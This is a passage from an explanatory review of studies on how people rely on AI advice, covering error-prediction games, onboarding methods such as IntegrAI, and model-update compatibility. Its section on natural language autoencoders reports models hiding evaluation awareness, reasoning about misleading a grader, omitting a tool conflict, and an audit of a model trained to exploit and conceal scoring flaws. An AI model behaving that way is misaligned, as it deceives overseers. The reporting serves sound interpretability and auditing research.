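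A right answer earned 12 points, minus a share for each sentence sent. People lost 6 points if they missed an error that led to a wrong answer. In 11 of the 16 passages, the translation contained such an error. Someone who sent nothing would finish with −6 points (5 × 12 − 11 × 6). Someone who sent everything would get every question right and score 0. To score well, people had to know where the translation was likely to be wrong, so the score measures that knowledge better than accuracy does.

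| Help | Questions right | Average score | Basic French | Intermediate | Fluent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.6% | 46.9 | 39.6 | 30.0 | 71.0 |
| Transcript of the French | 68.0% | 49.8 | 34.0 | 56.7 | 54.2 |
| Marked errors | 70.0% | 38.5 | 41.8 | 34.1 | 43.0 |

People who saw marked errors got the most questions right but had the lowest score, because they often sent every marked sentence whether it mattered or not. The marks were also better than real users could expect, because the software that made them had access to a correct English version.

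Transcripts seem to have helped people with intermediate French, who could see where the system had misheard a word. Fluent speakers scored lower with transcripts, perhaps because they read instead of listening. But each figure by language skill comes from only four to seven people. Weighting the three skill levels equally reduces the overall advantage of transcripts over no help from 2.9 points to about 1.4.

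People with some French improved as the game went on, while people with only basic French tended to send more sentences without choosing them better. Incomplete or unnatural English was one of the easiest warning signs to learn. Hardly anyone learned that the system did worse on sport than on science, although the participants knew every passage was about one or the other.

### When an answer replaces "I don't know"

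An answer in fluent prose can influence people even without an explanation. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in "Bend It Like Beckham". People could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that seldom appear in online text, so the AI's advice was nearly always wrong.

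The table shows how often people declined to answer. In the versions with money at stake, they gained 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one.

| Experiment | No AI | With AI | No AI, money at stake | With AI, money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | 36% | 6% | | |
| 1b (310) | 44% | 3% | | |
| 2 (812) | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 (843) | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
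| 4 (853) | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

In the first four experiments, people chose whether to ask the AI. In the last, its answer appeared automatically, and the results were similar. In experiment 2, when no money was at stake, access to the AI cut the share of right answers from 28% to 10% while raising average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9. Having money at stake made people consult the AI somewhat less and get more answers right, but they still rarely declined.

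With these payments, it is worth answering only if you are more likely to be right than wrong. People with the AI were right far less than half the time. But they had little way of knowing that this AI was bad at this kind of question, and someone used to reliable answers could reasonably expect another one. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation can't explain the result because the advice was wrong, but that was clear only in hindsight.

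The loss of accuracy also depends on the questions. The researchers used Step 3.5 Flash, but three stronger models they tried often answered correctly, though all of them failed on the hardest question. Even with better systems, people will probably still stop asking themselves whether they know enough to answer. The experiments didn't test whether people would ask themselves this again if the AI's answers expressed uncertainty.

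### What a summary of many outputs can get wrong

Suppose a language model reads 100 of a chatbot's answers to medical questions and summarises them as "The chatbot tells people to see a doctor". If only 30 of the answers give this advice, anyone who expects it in the next answer will usually be wrong. If two of the 100 recommend a dangerous dose, a summary of typical answers will probably leave them out, although they matter most.

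The VISLIX summary that attributed a dog detector's errors to towels and pillows was probably false. The list of patterns was incomplete because it omitted Tulu-3's phrase "I hope it is correct".

A developer can catch false statements in a summary by turning each sentence into a yes-or-no question and counting the outputs for which the answer is yes, preferably among outputs the language model has not read. The display could then show "30 of 100" next to the sentence about doctors.

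Researchers can estimate how much the summary left out, which counting can't reveal, by planting several known patterns in the collection, as Jiang and colleagues did, and checking how many the summary mentions.

### Translating internal activity into words

Explanations and summaries both depend on what a model writes, which may be becoming less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both findings make it more useful to examine a model's activations directly.

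Sparse autoencoders do this with a fixed list of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method developed at Anthropic that produces whole paragraphs instead:

1. The software records the target model's activations on one token, at one layer.
2. A "verbalizer", which starts as a copy of the target model, turns these activations into a short description.
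3. A "reconstructor", made from the early layers of another copy, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activations.
4. Training adjusts both networks to make the rebuilt activations closer to the originals.

The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

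An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstructor does no better than always returning the average. Before the main training, both networks are trained on another Claude model's summaries of ordinary text, because otherwise the descriptions are nonsense. This first stage gives an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, which the main training raises to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This training doesn't reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked some of them in other ways. Before Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the second line of a couplet about a carrot, the descriptions mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in a description, along with related words, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then ended the poem with the new rhyme about half the time, so the description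 had captured something that affected the output.

Another check helped researchers fix a fault in an early version of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or other languages. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the answer began, which suggested that the model had inferred the user's native language from weak clues. The researchers searched the training data and found English translations of foreign-language prompts paired with untranslated answers.

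Descriptions can also show what an answer leaves out. In one test, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum that equals 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. According to the descriptions, the model had worked out 491 before it used the tool, and a separate analysis of its internal features supported this.

However, many of the statements in these descriptions are false. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6, which show that statements about a text's theme were right 64% of the time, those about particular people or things 28%, and those about details 24%. A description might correctly give a passage's topic as Korean royal records but name a source that the passage never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore read the descriptions for themes and give more weight to statements that recur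 across neighbouring tokens, because those statements are more often true.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders* also tested whether accurate reconstruction indicates that descriptions are true. The researchers trained one translator in the usual way on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, and another that started from descriptions Claude had deliberately made false. The two reached almost the same FVE (0.70 and 0.68), although 99.3% of the second translator's statements about the text were implausible. Even for the normal translator, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main training.

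One likely reason is that descriptions usually end by quoting the last token correctly, and this part carries most of the information needed for reconstruction. A translator trained to write only this part reached an FVE of 0.67. The experiment used an older, smaller model and a fifth of the usual documents, so the rates of false statements don't apply to Opus 4.6. But it shows that a low reconstruction error doesn't guarantee a true description.

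These error rates cover statements that anyone can check against the text the model was reading. Auditors mostly want to know things they can't check this way, such as whether a model has recognised that it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned it in writing. The signs became more common when the researchers altered the model's activations to suggest a test, and tended to become rarer when they made the prompts more realistic. This supports using the measure to compare situations, but the percentages don't show how strongly the model "believes" it is being tested.

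Such caution is easily lost when someone retells the findings. The technical paper says that descriptions of one Claude Mythos Preview transcript "suggest" hidden reasoning about misleading a grader. *Natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic's plain-language account of the same work, says the descriptions "revealed" that the model was thinking about how to avoid detection.

The strongest evidence that the descriptions are useful comes from an audit of a model that researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide this. AI agents with access to the descriptions could work out this hidden motive without seeing the training data. Agents given sparse autoencoder features instead did not reliably do better than agents without them. The descriptions helped agents connect the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, to their cause,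 but did not help them find significantly more of those habits. Because the auditors were AI agents, the experiment does not show whether people who read the descriptions would predict the model's behaviour more accurately.

Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to monitor its models, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

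## Teaching people in advance where a system can be relied on

Designers can teach people where a system is strong and weak before they start using it, which researchers call onboarding. Confidence figures and explanations, by contrast, appear next to an answer, when people are already busy deciding. For example, a driver who has learned that a camera system misses stop signs in snow doesn't need a warning at every sign. But onboarding only works if people can learn the pattern and remember it.

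### What makes an error boundary easy to learn

Bansal and colleagues had people play a game with an AI called Marvin, and varied the pattern of Marvin's mistakes to see which patterns people could learn. Players decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. For each object, they could accept Marvin's answer or press a "compute" button that always gave the right one. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16 cents, and computing earned nothing. The defects were random, so players could make money only by learning when Marvin was wrong.

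One player's Marvin failed on small circles, but the player at first distrusted it only on the red ones. The player made most of their mistakes in the first 45 rounds, before working out that colour didn't matter.

Players earned less when Marvin failed on two kinds of object (such as red squares and small circles) than when it failed on one. They also tended to earn less when the objects had more visible features, since each mistake then had more possible explanations.

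Randomness in the errors was a bigger obstacle. When Marvin failed on 70% or 85% of the objects that fitted the pattern and on no others, players still improved over time. When Marvin failed on 85% of those objects and 15% of the rest, the share of players who made the best choice stayed near 50%. Real systems usually resemble this last case. In the earlier worked example, the AI is weak on a tenth of cases and gets half of those wrong, but it also gets about 5.6% of the rest wrong.

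The payoffs may have contributed to this result. Outside the pattern, accepting the noisier Marvin's answer earned only 1 cent on average (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16), so players had less reason to act on what they had learned. The researchers also excluded the lowest-scoring quarter of players to remove careless ones. This probably removed some players who had tried and failed to learn the pattern, which would make all the patterns look easier than they were.

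### Rules that people can work out

A complicated program can still follow a simple rule. Most people could predict whether a large language model will classify a post as political, although nobody can follow its billions of calculations. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski and colleagues propose that people can predict a program if and only if its rule is available (it comes to mind easily), compact (people can think of it as one concept) and aligned (the program applies the concept as they would).

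The researchers tested this with 25 ways of sorting a social media feed. The table shows some of them.

| How the feed was sorted | Condition it failed |
|---|---|
| Number of likes | None |
| Writing quality, as rated by GPT-4o | None |
| Commas as a share of all punctuation | Available |
| Writing quality or its reverse, depending on the number of likes | Compact |
| Number of likes with random noise added | Aligned |

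Each of the 1,250 participants saw political posts sorted in one of these ways, without being told the rule. They practised with feedback, then predicted which of two new posts would rank higher, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. On average, people were right 85% of the time if the rule met all three conditions and 54% of the time if it didn't. Even the hardest rule that met all three conditions had a higher accuracy (79.6%) than the easiest of the others (61.6%).

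Participants also described the rule they thought the feed followed. Those whose description fully matched the real rule predicted 97.5% of the pairs correctly, and those with a strong match predicted 90%. Only 133 people (11%) had a full or strong match, and 125 of them had seen a feed that met all three conditions. Finding the rule was therefore much harder than applying it. People often fell back on familiar ideas. When likes, replies and similar counts played no part in the sorting, 44% still thought they did. Others added features each time a prediction failed, until their theory was too vague to be proved wrong.

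About 8% of participants predicted correctly at least 80% of the time, although the rule they described matched the real one weakly or not at all. One participant put shorter posts first and scored 87%, when the feed used a ratio of likes, retweets and views. Such theories work because of hidden correlations among the posts and would fail where those correlations don't hold.

The experiment tested whether people could predict the order of posts, not whether they could predict errors. The test was also fairly easy, because each pair combined a very high-ranked post with a very low-ranked one. Still, the three conditions suggest which weak spots are worth teaching. "Stop signs in snow" seems to meet all three. Telling people about a rule can make it available, so one sentence from a teacher could probably fix the problem with commas, but a teacher can't remove noise.

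### Lessons that people write themselves

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, let people work out when to rely on a classifier from a few well-chosen examples. They assume that people facing a new case will follow the lesson of any similar example they have seen, and otherwise act as they did before. Their software picks examples one at a time, each time adding the one that should reduce errors most. If people learn this way and never apply a lesson too widely, the chosen examples give at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of the improvement possible with the best set of the same size.

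To test this, the researchers had 50 people answer questions about Wikipedia passages with help from a simulated AI that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others. For each of nine examples, people answered the question, saw the right answer and the AI's answer, looked at two contrasting cases, and wrote down a lesson. They were then given 15 new questions, and either answered each one themselves or left it to the AI without seeing its answer.

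Only 25 of the 50 wrote correct lessons. Another 14 wrote lessons that were too broad, too narrow, or about the type of question instead of the topic. One overly broad lesson was "AI is good at people", when the real topic was musicians. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant.

People who wrote correct lessons scored 62.8 out of 100 for how closely their answers matched the right ones, compared with 53.5 for the rest of the trained group. The lessons may not have caused the difference, because careful people may both write better lessons and answer better. The trained group as a whole scored 58.2, about the same as an untrained group (57.6). But the comparison favored the untrained group, who could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

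People with correct lessons also didn't always follow them. They scored only 53.4 on the questions they left to the AI, but would have scored 100 if they had used it only for topics it was good at.

### How IntegrAI writes and teaches the rules

Since half of the participants had drawn the wrong lessons, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, had software write them instead. Their method, IntegrAI, has five steps:

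1. **Collect decisions.** People do the task alone and with the AI. The software records their answers, the AI's answers and when people chose to use the AI.
2. **Find regions where people should change their behaviour.** The software looks for groups of similar cases in which people would make fewer mistakes by using the AI more, or by ignoring it more.
3. **Describe each region.** A language model reads descriptions of 15 cases from the region and five from outside it, and writes down what distinguishes the region.
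4. **Refine the description with counterexamples.** The software finds the case outside the region that fits the description best and the case inside that fits it worst. The language model sees both and rewrites the description. This step can be repeated several times.
5. **Teach the rules.** People go through one lesson for each region.

In step 2, the software calculates how much people would gain from a recommendation in region N:

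gain(N) = Σ (loss with people's current behaviour − loss if they follow the recommendation)

The sum runs over the cases in the region, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose a region contains 100 photographs taken at night. People usually ignore the AI on these and get 30 wrong, while the AI gets 18 wrong. The recommendation "use the AI" then has a gain of 12. A slice discovery algorithm, which uses only the AI's errors, might report the same region as a weakness and lead people to trust the AI less there.

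The counterexamples in step 4 can show what a description has left out. One region contained empty highways at night, but the first description didn't include that they were empty, because the captions never mentioned the absence of cars. The software then found a busy city street at night that seemed to fit the description. After two rounds of corrections, the description specified an "uncongested highway".

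Before the lessons, everyone reads a card with basic facts about the AI, including its accuracy on several kinds of case. In each lesson, the person tries one case from the region and learns whether they and the AI were right. They then see the description, the recommendation, and how accurate people and the AI are in that region. Lessons the person got wrong come up again at the end.

### Better at traffic lights, no better at exam questions

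Mozannar, Lee and colleagues tested IntegrAI on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads. In the other, they answered multiple-choice exam questions from the large MMLU collection with help from GPT-3.5-turbo. Some people saw IntegrAI's recommendations during the test, either after onboarding or instead of it. The table shows the percentage of right answers.

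| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| Person alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| Person with AI, no onboarding | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| Onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| Onboarding and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| Recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |

On the traffic-light task, people who received onboarding were 5.4 percentage points more accurate than people who didn't (the paper's introduction gives 5.2). The difference was significant after correcting for multiple comparisons (p = 0.042). People without onboarding had also read the card, so the improvement came from the lessons.

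It is less clear that IntegrAI's regions were responsible. Another group had shorter lessons based on slices from DOMINO, with no descriptions, and got 80.4% right. This was not significantly better than no onboarding, but the difference from IntegrAI's 82.6% could also be due to chance.

On the exam questions, onboarding had no effect. Showing only the recommendations seemed to do harm. Accuracy was about five points lower, though not significantly so after correction (p = 0.101), and people took six seconds longer per question. The researchers suggest that onboarding didn't help because GPT-3.5 was much better than the participants and because its explanations sometimes already included statements of uncertainty.

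### Why true lessons may not improve decisions

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for the reason for the failure on exam questions. They began by checking whether language models have weaknesses worth teaching. For a group of questions, they calculated two numbers:

coverage = the model's errors in the group / all of its errors

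error ratio = wrong answers in the group / right answers in the group

If a model makes 50 errors, and 15 of them are in a group of questions where it also gets 15 right, that group's coverage is 30% and its error ratio is 1. The researchers considered a group worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least a third of the group's questions wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo had such groups. In health, for example, two subjects accounted for 36.7% of its errors.

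The researchers then tested whether software could find these groups without being told the questions' subjects. Another language model rated the software's descriptions of the groups from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match). A simple method gave GPT-4o the questions that a model had got wrong and asked what they had in common. It scored about 3.6 on average over seven tests. IntegrAI scored about 2.9, which suggests that people in the earlier experiment may have learned from poor descriptions. But the researchers had set IntegrAI to look only for the AI's errors, while the original version also used data on people's decisions.

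Finally, they tested the teaching in a different way, by giving 20 people exam questions and lessons from the IntegrAI experiment and asking only whether they would use the AI for each question. After the lessons, 18 of the 20 were better at anticipating when the AI would fail. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the experiment had no untrained group, people saw the same 20 questions before and after the lessons, and the participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends.

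The lessons also misled people on some subjects. People's accuracy at anticipating failures fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios, though it rose from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics. The researchers found that people had applied descriptions to questions that the descriptions didn't clearly fit.

If people did learn something from these lessons, poor descriptions can't fully explain why their accuracy on the exam questions didn't improve. A simpler reason is that people often had no better answer of their own. At an error ratio of 0.5, the AI is right on two-thirds of the questions, while people alone were right on about 53% of all the exam questions. Someone who ignored the AI on a subject after learning it was weak there would often do worse. In the earlier example, overriding the AI raised accuracy to 93% because, in the tenth of cases where the AI was weak, people were right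 80% of the time and the AI only 50%.

### Teaching people about their own abilities

People therefore need to know how good they are at a task as well as how good the AI is. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review of 50 works, reports that people systematically lack the self-knowledge they need to delegate well. Only 10 of the 50 works modelled uncertainty about the person, such as whether they rely on the AI too much.

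Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Brin (2025) tested whether guidance about the abilities of both people and the AI would help. In a preregistered experiment, showing the AI's uncertainty improved neither people's decisions nor their mental models, compared with showing only its recommendations. In Jaki and colleagues' study of health professionals, however, information about uncertainty did improve mental models.

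When people also received the guidance, they were significantly more likely to rely on themselves when that was the right choice. Their overall performance improved only somewhat. The researchers had expected people's skill with numbers and familiarity with the display to matter, but in exploratory analyses, the difficulty and type of case seemed to matter more.

Guidance of this kind can correct a mistake that a list of the AI's weaknesses would not. A doctor may know that the AI is unreliable on a rare disease and still overestimate their own ability to diagnose it. IntegrAI's lessons address this by showing how accurate people are on average in each region, so a specialist in the disease might be right to ignore a recommendation that is good advice for most doctors.

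### When an update makes the lessons wrong

When a developer updates a system, what people have learned about it can become out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses a system that is right about 95% of patients and has learned to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right about 98% of patients but makes mistakes on elderly ones. The doctor may now accept wrong advice on patients for whom the old advice was reliable.

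The researchers measure how well an update preserves the old version's successes with a compatibility score:

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

In the doctor's example, the old version is right about 950 of 1,000 patients and the new one is wrong about 20. Even if the old version was right about all 20, the score is 930 / 950, or about 98%. A high score can therefore hide a serious problem, because all 20 could be patients whose results the doctor no longer checks. A narrower version of the test looks only at cases where the person trusts the system, but it requires the developer to know what each user believes.

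To see how updates affect people, the researchers raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85% halfway through a game of 150 rounds. For some players, the update only removed errors. For example, Marvin might have failed on all blue squares before and only on small blue squares afterwards. These players earned more than they would have without the update. For other players, the update introduced new kinds of mistakes, and they earned less than they would have with the old, less accurate version.

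The payoffs help explain this. A player who always knew when to trust Marvin would gain only 15 cents from the update over the remaining 75 rounds (0.05 × 75 × 4 cents). Accepting a single wrong answer cost 16 cents, which was more than that entire gain. With a smaller penalty or a longer game, players might have gained overall once they had learned the new pattern.

Ordinary retraining can greatly change which cases a model gets wrong. Researchers trained models on 200 cases and then on 5,000 to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital. The new models were better overall, but they were right on only 40% to 76% of the cases that the old models had got right.

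Developers can reduce this problem by penalising new errors during training:

total loss = L + λ × D

L is the usual measure of error. D equals L on cases that the old model got right and zero on the others, so the new model's mistakes on the first group count 1 + λ times as much. Up to a point, raising λ made the models more compatible with little loss of performance. Beyond that point, further gains in compatibility came with larger losses of performance.

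Updates can also make lessons about language models too pessimistic. Stringham and colleagues tested models on the same school mathematics problems and found five weaknesses worth teaching in GPT-3.5-turbo but only one in the newer GPT-4o. At least four of the five lessons would therefore have been out of date for someone who switched to GPT-4o, and most of the answers they rejected by following those lessons would have been right.

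Software can write new lessons for each version of a model, but people also have to unlearn the old ones. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* recommends telling users about changes to a model so that they know when to adjust their expectations. None of these experiments taught people about one model and then tested them on its successor. Players could relearn Marvin's mistakes because they saw the result of every decision immediately, while a doctor may not find out for weeks that a model's advice on elderly patients has become worse.
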